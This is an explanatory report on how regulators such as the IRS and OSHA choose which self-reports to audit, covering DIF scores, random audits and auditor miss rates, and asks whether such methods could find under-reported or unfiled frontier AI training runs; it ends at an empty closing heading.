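# Risk-based audit selection as a way to find unreported frontier AI training runs

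## Why do regulators choose which self-reports to audit?

Risk-based audit selection is a method for deciding which reports a regulator should check when it cannot check them all. The regulator estimates how likely each report is to be wrong, or how large the error is likely to be, and audits the reports that rank highest. Tax agencies have worked this way for decades, and workplace-safety agencies do something similar with injury records. More recently, lawmakers have begun to require developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) to report the size of their training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data). So far, no AI regulator appears to use risk scores to select these reports for audit.

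### Why most reports go unaudited

In a self-reporting regime, the regulated party reports its own facts, such as its income, its emissions or the size of a training run, and the regulator checks only some of the reports. Regulators rely on these reports because the regulated party already has the facts. A tax agency could post an official beside the till to learn what a restaurant earns, but it cannot do that for every restaurant. Instead, it asks the owner, penalizes false answers, and sends officials to check only the cases that look doubtful.

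Regulators sometimes audit only a very small share of self-reports. Individuals in the United States filed about 161 million income tax returns for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* counts about 510,000 of these, or 0.3 percent, as audited or under audit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The audit rate rises steeply with income and company size. It was 6.6 percent for people who reported income of $10 million or more, and 35.9 percent for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, which filed only 512 returns.

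Regulators choose which self-reports to audit mainly because staff time is limited. A tax audit is a review of a taxpayer's books and records, and the more complex ones require an agent to meet the taxpayer or a representative. The number of IRS examination and collection employees fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026, according to inspector general figures in CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. New audits of individuals fell by 30 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

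For the other 99.7 percent, the IRS uses computers to match returns against third-party reports, meaning information about the taxpayer from someone else, such as an employer or a bank. The IRS's *Compliance presence* page lists 987,460 cases closed through this matching in fiscal year 2025, about twice the number of audits. Outside records make taxpayers much more honest. *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that taxpayers are 99 percent accurate in reporting wages, which employers also report. For income with little or no outside reporting, the net misreporting rate is about 55 percent. The choice of whom to audit therefore matters most where the regulator has only the filer's own report.

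### Choosing by lot, by rule or by score

The simplest way to choose reports is at random. Filers cannot avoid a random audit by changing what they report. Random audits also let an agency estimate how common violations are across all filers, which it cannot do by auditing only suspicious reports. However, random audits find few violations when most reports are accurate. If 2 reports in 100 are wrong, about 98 of every 100 random audits will find no errors.

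Fixed rules give a higher yield. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, uses employers' annual injury summaries to decide where to send inspectors. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) sets out the criteria for workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees. A workplace goes on the inspection list if its reported rate of injuries leading to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer is above the cut-off for its sector, either manufacturing or all other industries. It is also listed if that rate was at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and kept rising from 2021 through 2023.

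Such a rule is easy to explain and leaves inspectors little room for favoritism. But it rewards employers who leave injuries out of the summary, because a low reported rate keeps a workplace off the high-rate list. OSHA therefore adds a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates to test whether the data are reliable. The agency considers the program effective. In 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, it found more violations per inspection than in its other planned inspections outside construction, although serious violations were about equally common. OSHA did not compare these workplaces with ones chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much the rule itself helps inspectors find violations.

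An audit score is a number that ranks each report by how likely an audit is to find a violation, or by how large the violation is likely to be. A score can combine dozens of entries, none of which would be suspicious alone, whereas a rule might look at one injury rate. The regulator then audits reports in ranked order, as far as its staff allows. The best-known example is the IRS's Discriminant Function, or DIF, which depends on data from random audits. In its manual, the IRS (2026) tells staff that results from these research audits will be used in future selection models, including the DIF formula.

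A high score usually leads to a flag, which is a decision to look further at a report or site, not a finding of violation. Many flags never become audits. In fiscal year 2013, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the main selection process for in-person audits of small businesses and self-employed people identified about 1.6 million returns as potentially the most noncompliant. The IRS selected about 77,500 of them, or 5 percent. People did much of the narrowing. GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, an early account of the system, describes reviewers who read the attachments that the computer could not and then decided whether an audit was worthwhile.

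### Measuring whether a score works

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, 10 of which contain a violation, and its risk score flags 26 of the 100 for audit. The numbers in the table are invented and are based on the assumption that an audit always reveals whether a report contains a violation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Compliant | 18 | 72 | 90 |
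| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all reports, firms or sites that are in violation, which in this example is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the score flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the score flags, here 18 out of 90, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations, here 8 out of 26, or about 31 percent.

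Although the false-positive rate here is 20 percent, more than two thirds of the flags fall on compliant filers, because they far outnumber violators. People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, so they may expect four flags in five to be correct. The score is still useful, because auditing the 26 reports it flags would find eight violations, while auditing 26 chosen at random would find two or three on average.

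A regulator that audits only the reports it flags can calculate its precision but nothing else in the table. It will not find the two violations it missed, so it cannot calculate sensitivity or the base rate. To estimate those, it also has to audit some unflagged reports, and the fairest way to choose them is at random.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

For AI developers, the counterpart of income on a tax return is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. A developer can estimate training compute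 by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and the running time. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days would perform about 10^25 operations.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked the order.

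Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but they regulate the number of operations used to train it because capabilities are difficult to measure and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers have to plan their compute before training starts, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that outsiders can check the figure without seeing a company's proprietary information. For example, cloud providers already bill their customers by chip-hours. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

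The proxy is far from perfect. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. There is also no standard method for counting training compute. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and it warns that this fails if regulators cannot tell who has crossed the threshold.

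### Under-reporting and non-filing

A developer, like a taxpayer, can fail to report fully to a regulator in two ways. Under-reporting means filing a report that understates the facts, and non-filing means not filing a required report at all. A plumber who earns $90,000 under-reports by declaring $60,000, or becomes a non-filer by sending in no return. Either failure can be inadvertent or deliberate, and GAO counts both kinds.

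Erben and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI. A developer would be under-reporting if its paperwork gave the running time of the 30-day training run above as 20 days. The reported total would drop from just over 10^25 FLOP to about 7 × 10^24, and the model would appear to fall below the EU threshold. Non-filing means the developer never tells the regulator that the run took place.

A score computed from filings can catch developers who under-report but not those who never file, because it works by finding entries that fit badly with each other or with what similar filers report. It will also miss some under-reporting. Under one check that Erben and colleagues propose, developers estimate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the size of the model and its training data, and a gap of more than tenfold counts as evidence of non-compliance. This check would miss the developer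 who reported 30 days as 20, because that changes the total by a factor of only 1.5, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

In taxation, under-reporting is a much larger problem than non-filing. The IRS (2024) projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022. Of this, $539 billion came from understated returns, $63 billion from people who did not file on time, and $94 billion from tax that people reported but did not pay on time. The IRS based these projections on audits of 2014–2016 returns, and they were still the latest official figures in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The split may be different among AI developers. Employers and banks tell the IRS about many of the people who fail to file, which probably reduces non-filing, and an AI regulator may have no comparable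 source.

Selecting audits only from the reports that arrive can also encourage firms not to file, because a firm that sends nothing cannot receive a high score. OSHA's inspection list therefore includes a random sample of workplaces that failed to send their injury summaries, which OSHA says is meant to discourage employers from withholding the data to avoid inspection. This works only because OSHA can tell which employers should have reported, whereas a regulator that does not know a training run took place cannot include it in such a sample.

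The tax model also depends on large numbers of returns. The IRS can build its scores from random audits and apply them to more than 160 million individual returns a year, whereas Erben and colleagues suggest that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It is unclear whether the methods tax agencies use to pick returns would also work for choosing which AI developers' filings to review.

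## How does a tax agency turn a return into an audit score?

The IRS derives its DIF score formula from returns it has already audited. Its statisticians compare the returns that needed a large correction with those that needed little or none, and find a formula that separates the two groups. Computers apply the formula to new returns, and staff review the highest-scoring returns to decide which to audit.

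### From manual sorting to a formula

Until the 1960s, IRS examiners chose returns for audit by reading through them. Hundreds of the most experienced examiners sorted millions of returns by hand each year, according to *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income Pose Significant Compliance Risk* (2020), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. The sorting took them away from audits, they could not get through every return, and they did not all apply the same standards.

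In 1963 the IRS programmed the examiners' criteria into a computer, which picked out far more returns than the agency could audit. The IRS then tried ranking returns by how many criteria each one met. According to *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker's account from inside the agency, this worked better but treated every criterion as independent and equally important, so a very implausible deduction counted no more than a slightly odd one.

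The IRS wanted weights based on evidence, so it turned to discriminant analysis, a method that uses several measurements to decide which group something belongs to. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced it in 1936, using petal and sepal measurements to tell species of iris apart. The resulting score, DIF, went into full use at the IRS in 1971.

### Returns with known outcomes

Discriminant analysis needs examples whose group is already known. The examples for DIF came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which the IRS audited a random sample of individual returns in depth about every three years. Ordinary audits would have been a poor substitute because examiners had picked those returns for looking suspicious.

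The IRS divides the sample into audit classes, mainly by income and by whether the taxpayer has a business or a farm, and builds a separate formula for each class. A $20,000 travel deduction is less surprising from a self-employed consultant than from a cashier.

The statisticians also had to decide which returns counted as needing an audit. Hiniker describes how they sorted the returns in each class by audit result and found four distinct groups: returns where the tax fell significantly, hardly changed, rose moderately or rose a lot. They built the formula using only the returns where the tax hardly changed or rose a lot. Returns with a moderate increase had a profile between those two, so their scores would fall in the middle anyway. Returns where the tax fell had no distinctive profile, and their scores were scattered across the whole range.

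Hiniker writes that it later became "politically unacceptable to the administrators" to leave out people who had overpaid. The IRS therefore began to group returns by the size of the change in either direction, and accepted that the formula would probably separate them less well.

### Weighting the lines of a return

A linear discriminant score is a weighted sum:

Score = λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + … + λₙXₙ

Each X is the value of one item on the return, and each λ (lambda) is that item's weight. In the textbook method, the weights are λ = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the items' average values in the high-change and low-change groups. S is a matrix that records how much the items vary and how closely they move together. An item gets a large weight if its average differs greatly between the groups relative to its variation within them. Using S also avoids counting the same evidence twice when two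 items tend to rise together, such as car expenses and parking. The method assumes that S is the same for both groups. If it is not, a formula with squared terms would be more accurate, though a linear one can still be useful.

The method works best with bell-shaped data, but on many lines of a tax return most people report little and a few report a great deal. The IRS therefore replaced each amount with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of high-change returns with an amount in a given range divided by the share of low-change returns in the same range. In Hiniker's hypothetical example, 20 percent of high-change returns report between $201 and $225 on some line, compared with 8 percent of low-change returns, so any amount in that range becomes 2.5. Amounts above $450 are five times as common among low-change returns, so they become 0.2. About ten ranges per line were usually enough.

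The following example uses invented ranges, percentages and weights to show how this produces a score. A self-employed designer claims $14,000 in car expenses, $500 in gifts to charity and $6,000 for a home office.

| Item | High-change returns in this range | Low-change returns in this range | Ratio | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car expenses, $14,000 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
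| Gifts to charity, $500 | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Home office, $6,000 | 24% | 12% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | | | 9.8 |

A second designer claims $3,000 in car expenses, $4,000 in gifts and no home office. If the ratios for these are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.8, the score is 3.7. With a cutoff of 8, only the first return would go forward for review. Its score of 9.8 means that it looks more like returns that needed large corrections in past audits. The score is not a probability or an amount of tax.

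The real formulas had more items, usually 10 to 15. Statisticians began with many items and repeatedly removed the least useful one until removing another would have made the formula noticeably worse.

The statisticians also derived each formula twice. Most returns are compliant and fairly easy to recognize, so they strongly influenced the first version, but the IRS cared only about the order of the highest-scoring returns. The statisticians therefore used the first formula to discard roughly the lower-scoring half of the sample and derived a second from the rest. According to Hiniker, this made the ranking of the highest-scoring returns about 10 to 15 percent more accurate, and the IRS used only the second formula on new returns.

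Before adopting DIF, the IRS compared it with the older methods on 13,000 returns from an earlier year. Each method selected returns as if the agency could audit 10 percent of them. Examiners then audited every return that any method had selected, and DIF was best at identifying returns with a large change in tax. The comparison was fair because all the methods worked from the same returns, but it is more than 50 years old.

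### From score to audit

The IRS gives a DIF score to every individual return, to partnership returns, and to the returns of corporations with less than $10 million in assets. The returns of larger corporations go straight to human reviewers, according to the IRS manual chapter *Workload Identification and Survey Procedures* (2023). DIF therefore does not cover the companies that most resemble frontier AI developers in size and complexity.

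Each year, headquarters sets a cutoff score for each class, based partly on how many returns the examiners will need. In the manual's example, planners need 1,000 returns from one class. The smallest standard band with enough returns contains the 1,644 highest-scoring returns, and the lowest score in the band, 735, becomes the cutoff. The equivalent cutoff in another class is 591, so a return that scores 700 would qualify for review only in the second class.

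Most returns above the cutoff are not reviewed, because local offices order only as many as they can handle. GAO found that IRS staff reviewed only 151,836 of the 1.6 million returns that DIF flagged in fiscal year 2013.

The IRS needs these reviewers, known as classifiers, partly because DIF scores the whole return and does not identify which line is doubtful. A classifier reads the return and marks the issues to examine or accepts it as filed. In the invented example, a classifier might accept the first designer's car expenses after seeing that her clients are spread over three states. To prevent one person from controlling the whole process, the IRS does not let staff audit returns they classified, and managers check about 10 percent of classifiers' decisions.

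DIF is one of many ways to select a return for audit, along with whistleblower tips and links to a taxpayer already under audit. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999), DIF accounted for 59 percent of face-to-face audits of individual returns received from 1992 to 1994. TIGTA found that it accounted for 45 percent of the individual audits that field examiners in the small-business division closed in fiscal years 2014 through 2018. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of audits, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

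### Why the weights are secret

A taxpayer who knew the weights could lower a return's score without paying more tax. Suppose the first designer moves $5,000 from car expenses to office supplies, which the invented formula doesn't include. If the ratio for $9,000 in car expenses is 1.0, the return's score drops four points to 5.8, below the cutoff. The tax bill and any error in it stay the same.

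US law allows the IRS to keep the formulas secret for this kind of reason. Under section 6103 of the tax code, the agency does not have to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment, collection or enforcement. In legal advice on what to hand over in a lawsuit, the IRS (2019) concluded that it could also withhold an individual return's DIF score.

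Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the formulas are accurate or fair. Even inside the IRS, only a few staff have access to the details of how DIF is developed. TIGTA found in 2020 that the IRS had last updated its main documents on the process in 2014, and that about 13 years had passed between its two most recent evaluations of alternative methods. TIGTA was concerned that the IRS could lose knowledge of the process as staff left.

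### A shrinking research sample

The formulas depend on random audits, and the IRS now does far fewer of them. The last of the older compliance surveys of individuals covered tax year 1988. Their replacement, the National Research Program, started with about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and drew a smaller sample for every tax year from 2006 through 2021. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the annual sample ranged from 12,500 to 14,200 returns for tax years 2007 through 2014, but was about 4,000 for 2017 and 2018. The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources. Its research officials told TIGTA that difficulty maintaining the program could make DIF less accurate.

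To get more out of fewer audits, the IRS began a pilot that uses machine learning to choose the research sample. For tax year 2019 it drew 4,000 returns in the traditional way, at random within groups of similar taxpayers. It chose another 4,000 with the help of models that predict how likely each return is to be wrong and how much tax is at stake. The second set had two parts:

- For 1,500 returns, the IRS grouped taxpayers by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then drew at random from each group. Every return had some chance of selection, so these audits can still be used to estimate error rates for all taxpayers.
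- For the other 2,500, it chose returns where the models predicted a large change in tax. These audits should find more money, but they reveal less about returns that the models consider safe.

The IRS stopped using the traditional method after tax year 2019, before it had the full results of the comparison. The new samples also contain fewer returns of some types. They include fewer than 500 claims a year for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, down from more than 2,500. The agency has since documented how the models work, but in May 2025 officials told GAO that they had paused work on a process for validating them because of competing priorities.

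The IRS has also introduced newer models for selecting ordinary audits, which it trains on current returns rather than past audit results, according to TIGTA (2025). Such a model can learn which returns are unusual, but it needs audit results to learn which of those are wrong. TIGTA recommended using past results to monitor and improve the models.

Even a large random sample would contain some wrong results, because auditors miss some under-reporting. The IRS estimates how much they miss by comparing examiners with one another and calculating what the best of them would have found. For tax years 2014 through 2016, this adjustment raised the estimated annual tax lost to under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether the adjusted figure is too high or too low. If it is even roughly right, some returns in the low-change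 group belong to people who successfully hid income, and a formula built from them will give similar returns low scores.

### A separate score for missing income

Hidden income, such as cash a shopkeeper never recorded, is especially hard to detect from a return because, unlike an inflated deduction, it doesn't appear on any line that a formula can weigh. The IRS therefore developed a second score, the Unreported Income DIF, which uses the rest of the return to estimate how likely income is to be missing. The agency began using it in 2002, according to a 2004 IRS description.

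The IRS's *Testing The UI-DIF Formulas* (2002) describes a quick trial of the score. Eleven specialists each reviewed 400 returns without knowing their scores and decided whether each return should be audited for unreported income. Half of the returns had scores in the top 2 percent, and half had scores in the bottom 50 percent. The specialists together recommended auditing 188 of the 200 high-scoring returns and only 40 of the 200 low-scoring ones.

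These results probably make the score look better than it was. For each class of return, the researchers set the number of votes that counted as a recommendation at whatever level best matched the scores. The average specialist would have audited only 130 of the high-scoring returns and 50 of the low-scoring ones. The trial also involved no new audits, so it showed that the score agreed with experts, not that either was right. The paper strongly recommended using the score for businesses other than farms, but advised against using it for people without a business.

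### Matching returns to outside records

When a third party also reports a taxpayer's income, the IRS can check directly whether any is missing from the return, rather than estimate the chance. Several months after taxpayers file, the Automated Underreporter program compares their returns with third-party reports. If a bank reports $800 in interest and the taxpayer reports $300, the program finds the $500 gap, and the IRS can ask the taxpayer to explain it.

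Matching requires no training sample, weights or secrecy. A worker who knows that her employer has reported her wages to the IRS has little reason to misstate them, whereas a designer who knows the DIF weights could use them to avoid an audit. But matching covers only what third parties report. A bank can confirm the interest on a plumber's savings account but not how many customers paid him in cash.

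*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment in Denmark that measured how much more people evade tax when no one else reports their income. It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

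The audits found evasion rates of 0.3 percent on income reported by third parties and 37 percent on income that only the taxpayer reported, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat*. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income in Denmark, so these rates imply that people evaded tax on about 2 percent of income overall.

The experiment did not randomly assign third-party reporting. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as business owners, may differ from employees in other ways that explain some of the gap. The audits probably also missed some income that left no records, in which case the true rate for self-reported income was higher than 37 percent.

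The effects of the audits and letters are more certain, because the researchers assigned both at random. Kleven and colleagues found that previous audits and threatening letters each had a significant effect on self-reported income, but no effect on income reported by third parties. The experiment did not test an audit score. But if outside records already keep 95 percent of income almost free of evasion, even a perfect score could find very little there, so its value would depend on how well it worked on the other 5 percent.

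## How often do score-selected audits find anything?

When the IRS uses DIF scores to choose which individuals to audit, it usually finds an error, but random audits find one almost as often. The score's main benefit is that the errors found are larger. Results for complex businesses are much weaker. In a program that used machine learning to help choose audits of the largest US partnerships, 33 of the first 36 cases to close left the return unchanged.

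### DIF-selected and random audits

In fiscal year 2016, the no-change rate was 12 percent for DIF-selected audits of individuals and 13 percent for random audits, according to TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019). Both figures cover audits by revenue agents, the examiners who handle the more complex cases in person.

The 87 percent figure does not apply to all returns, because revenue agents see the complicated ones. The IRS closes some of the simplest returns in its random sample without contacting the taxpayer and handles others by mail. In *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, Risler, Fieman and colleagues (2022) add that random audits usually check more items than other audits do, which gives examiners more chances to find small errors.

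DIF does much better when measured in money. In fiscal years 2014 through 2018, the average DIF-selected audit of an individual added $15,185 in tax, compared with $5,952 for a random audit, according to TIGTA's 2020 review. This fits the formula's purpose, since the IRS builds it to find returns that need a large correction.

In its 2019 review, TIGTA also tested whether returns with higher scores had larger corrections. It took 3,430 audits of DIF-selected returns filed in 2015 and divided each of 11 audit classes into four bands by score. In seven classes, the top band did not have the highest average increase in tax. The IRS objected to the narrow time period and the choice of bands, so TIGTA repeated the test on about 41,000 audits, with 20 bands per class. This time, a lower band had the highest average increase in nine classes.

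A useful score could easily fail the second test, because a few very large assessments can give any one of 20 bands the largest average. In one class that failed, the average rose from $3,421 in the lowest band to $7,200 in the highest, but the fifteenth band averaged slightly more, at $7,426. Another class showed no upward trend, with an average of $3,610 in the lowest band and $2,933 in the highest.

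The IRS also pointed out that the audited returns came from the top 2 to 3 percent of scores. Comparing these returns reveals little about how they differ from the other 97 percent, just as a university cannot judge its entrance exam by looking only at the students it admitted. TIGTA replied that these are the returns the IRS actually audits. TIGTA's results suggest that, within this group, a higher score does not reliably predict how much tax an audit will add. The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to investigate why, and said it had already updated the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes.

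### A simple rule that found more money

TIGTA's 2020 review compared DIF with a rule that anyone could apply by reading the return. Across 1,142 audited returns that included a business with no receipts and claimed business losses of at least $100,000, the average audit added $53,183 in tax, three and a half times the DIF average. When the losses were below $100,000, the average was $9,422.

The comparison probably makes the rule look more effective than it is. The IRS had already chosen these 1,142 returns for audit by one method or another, and it may have passed over similar returns that looked easier to explain. TIGTA also counted 33,176 unselected returns with losses that large, and nobody knows what audits of those would have found.

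Three regional IRS projects provide better evidence, because examiners set out to audit returns that met particular criteria. TIGTA redacted the criteria, but all three projects involved people with their own businesses.

| Region | Extra tax per audit hour: project | Extra tax per audit hour: DIF | No-change rate: project | No-change rate: DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | $857 | $574 | 6% | 10% |
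| Southwest | $562 | $507 | 6% | 18% |
| Western | $1,001 | $644 | 8% | 9% |

In two of the regions, the project audits added slightly less tax per return than DIF audits, but they took fewer hours. The IRS did not assign returns to the two methods at random, and the DIF audits may have covered a wider range of businesses. Even so, the project's rules roughly matched or beat the DIF score, which is enough to justify a proper trial. TIGTA recommended a national trial for businesses with large losses and no receipts, but the IRS refused, saying its existing methods already found the most productive returns.

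### Machine learning without feedback

One of the IRS's newer models predicts each line of an individual return from the other lines, then gives higher risk scores to lines that differ more from the prediction. DIF still chooses the returns, and the model gives the examiner the three most suspicious items on each one. The model has replaced the human reviewers who used to mark issues on these returns, and the IRS moved 14 of them to audit work.

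A similar model scores corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. Nearly half of the audits that the previous formula selected in fiscal years 2015 through 2018 ended in no change. It is unclear whether the new model does better. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS had no specific data on the results of audits the model selected.

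The IRS had tested its models against past audits before using them, but it did not routinely feed new audit results back into them, partly because the results came too late. For tax year 2021, the first audits of individual returns began in October 2022, and most audits were still open when the model ran for the last time in February 2023. TIGTA suggested that if examiners repeatedly found nothing wrong with an item that the model had marked, later versions could stop recommending it. The IRS agreed to use audit results in this way, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

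To use feedback, the IRS would also have to decide what counts as success. In a pilot of another model, which would select individual returns rather than items, audits brought in more tax per hour but ended in no change more often. The IRS might accept that trade if it cares more about revenue than about sparing honest taxpayers an audit. It had not decided whether to use the model.

### The largest partnerships

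A partnership generally pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. A partner can be a person, a company or another partnership, so income may pass through many layers before it reaches someone who owes tax. Partnerships with at least $10 million in assets filed 334,686 returns for tax year 2023, more than twice as many as for 2011. Over the same period, the share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

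To choose better cases, the IRS built a model to find outliers, such as unusually high expenses, and had tax specialists identify risky types of transactions. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large Partnership Returns* (2026) tracks the first returns through this process.

| Stage, tax year 2021 | Returns |
|---|---|
| Partnerships with more than $10 million in assets that the model analyzed | 282,884 |
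| Partnerships that counted as "large" | 1,617 |
| Returns sent to human reviewers | 150 |
| Returns chosen for audit | 78 |
| Total after adding partnerships with related transactions | 82 |

According to TIGTA's 2025 review, the IRS first identified the "large" partnerships and then assessed the risk of each one, so the 1,617 were not all suspicious. The agency also spread the 150 returns across industries, so they were not necessarily the 150 with the highest risk. The 82 it finally selected had average assets of more than $10 billion.

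By December 31, 2025, about two years after selection, 36 of the 82 cases had closed, 43 were still under audit and 3 had no examiner. Thirty-three of the closed cases (92 percent) ended in no change. The other three either ended in an adjustment or closed without an audit, and TIGTA redacted how many fell into each group. Across partnerships of all sizes, the no-change rate for tax year 2021 was 47 percent.

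The 92 percent figure will probably fall, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. An examiner who finds an error has to document it, calculate the tax and often argue with the partnership's advisers. Suppose half the audits in a group will find errors, and those take four years while the others take two. After three years, every closed audit would be a no-change, even though half of the selections were right.

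Even so, the early results are poor. Even if all 46 unfinished cases led to adjustments, 33 of the 82 returns, or 40 percent, would have ended in no change. If none did, the no-change rate would be at least 96 percent. TIGTA called the results preliminary but said the IRS might need to refine its selection models.

It is harder to say whether the model did worse than random selection, because the IRS did not audit a random sample of large partnerships for comparison. It also did not pilot the model before using it. The agency has since begun to review some returns that the model rated as having no risk, which could show whether the model is missing obvious problems.

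The selection process also had a gap unrelated to the quality of the score. The IRS ran the model only once, so it excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023. Most partnerships use the calendar year, but one whose accounting year ends in June can file later and could have avoided this check. The IRS agreed to run the process several times a year.

### What happened to the 483 letters

In a separate project, the IRS used a simple rule to find partnerships whose balance sheet totals at the end of one year did not match those at the start of the next. A partnership that ends one year with $50 million in assets and begins the next with $44 million must attach an explanation. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies and asked them to explain or correct the figures.

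The IRS accepted replies from 138 partnerships and rejected replies from 182, for reasons such as inadequate documentation. Another 163 did not reply. In total, 345 partnerships, or 71 percent, gave no satisfactory explanation, and the letters did not lead to an audit of any of them.

According to TIGTA, the IRS had planned for two agents to review each reply at the same time, but it was short of staff, so the second agent began only after the first had finished. The IRS usually has three years from filing to assess more tax, and it generally does not open an audit with less than 12 months left in that period. In April 2024 it gave up on auditing these returns, partly to free staff for higher-priority work such as the 82 large partnerships.

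The letters were good at finding returns that needed an explanation, but only audits could have shown how many of the partnerships owed more tax, because a discrepancy can come from a bookkeeping mistake that doesn't affect taxable income. TIGTA thought it unfair that partnerships that ignored the letters faced no consequences while others spent time and money replying.

### What a no-change result shows

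A no-change result means that the auditor did not adjust the return, either because it was accurate or because the auditor missed an error. This ambiguity matters especially for partnerships, because auditors struggle to trace transactions through several layers of owners.

Suppose a score selects 100 returns and 80 of them contain errors, but auditors find errors in only 60 percent of those 80. The audits would change 48 returns, so the no-change rate would be 52 percent even though 80 percent of the flags were correct. A regulator that assumed the unchanged returns had no errors would think its score was much less precise than it was.

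An audit can change a return without confirming a violation. Some audits end in a refund because the taxpayer paid too much. In audits of tax credits for low-income people, the IRS may disallow a claim because the taxpayer did not respond. GAO warned that if the IRS used such results to plan future audits, it could end up selecting people who tend not to reply rather than people who broke the rules.

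The no-change rate also does not reflect the size of the errors. Hess and colleagues' *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (2024), which TIGTA cites, reports that audits of complex partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar they cost. A few very large adjustments can pay for many audits that find nothing, so a high no-change rate does not prove that a program wastes money.

### How much do auditors miss?

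In 1976, the IRS tested its auditors by not giving them the documents that employers, banks and others had filed about taxpayers' income. It later compared the documents with the audit results. For every dollar of unreported income the auditors found, they missed another $2.28. The IRS used this ratio for years to adjust its estimates of unpaid tax.

Its current method compares examiners with one another. A statistical model jointly estimates how likely a return is to be wrong, how large the error is, and how much of the error a particular examiner tends to find. Examiners generally need at least 15 audits involving the type of income in question before the model can estimate that share for them individually.

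In Risler and colleagues' annual figures for tax years 2014 through 2016, the adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of tax lost to under-reporting by individuals, but its effect varies widely by type of income. The IRS calculated the ratios before rounding the dollar amounts.

| Source of missing tax | Found by auditors | After adjustment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | $3 billion | $7 billion | 2.7 |
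| Self-employed people outside farming | $34 billion | $80 billion | 2.3 |
| Partnerships, closely held corporations, estates and trusts | $6 billion | $25 billion | 4.2 |
| All individual income tax | $145 billion | $278 billion | 1.9 |

By this estimate, auditors found only about a quarter of the tax missing on partnership-type income. The audits were of individuals who received such income, not of the partnerships themselves, so the ratio cannot be applied directly to the 82 large cases. Still, it suggests that some no-change results in this area are wrong.

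The adjusted figure may still be too low for complex businesses, because the method cannot fully account for income that even the best examiners would miss. In *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax*, Johns and Rosenbaum (2024) warn that people with high incomes may look more honest than they are, because income from large partnerships and offshore accounts is exceptionally hard to detect. GAO criticized the IRS for not investigating what accounts for the undetected amounts.

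### Workplace inspections chosen by lot

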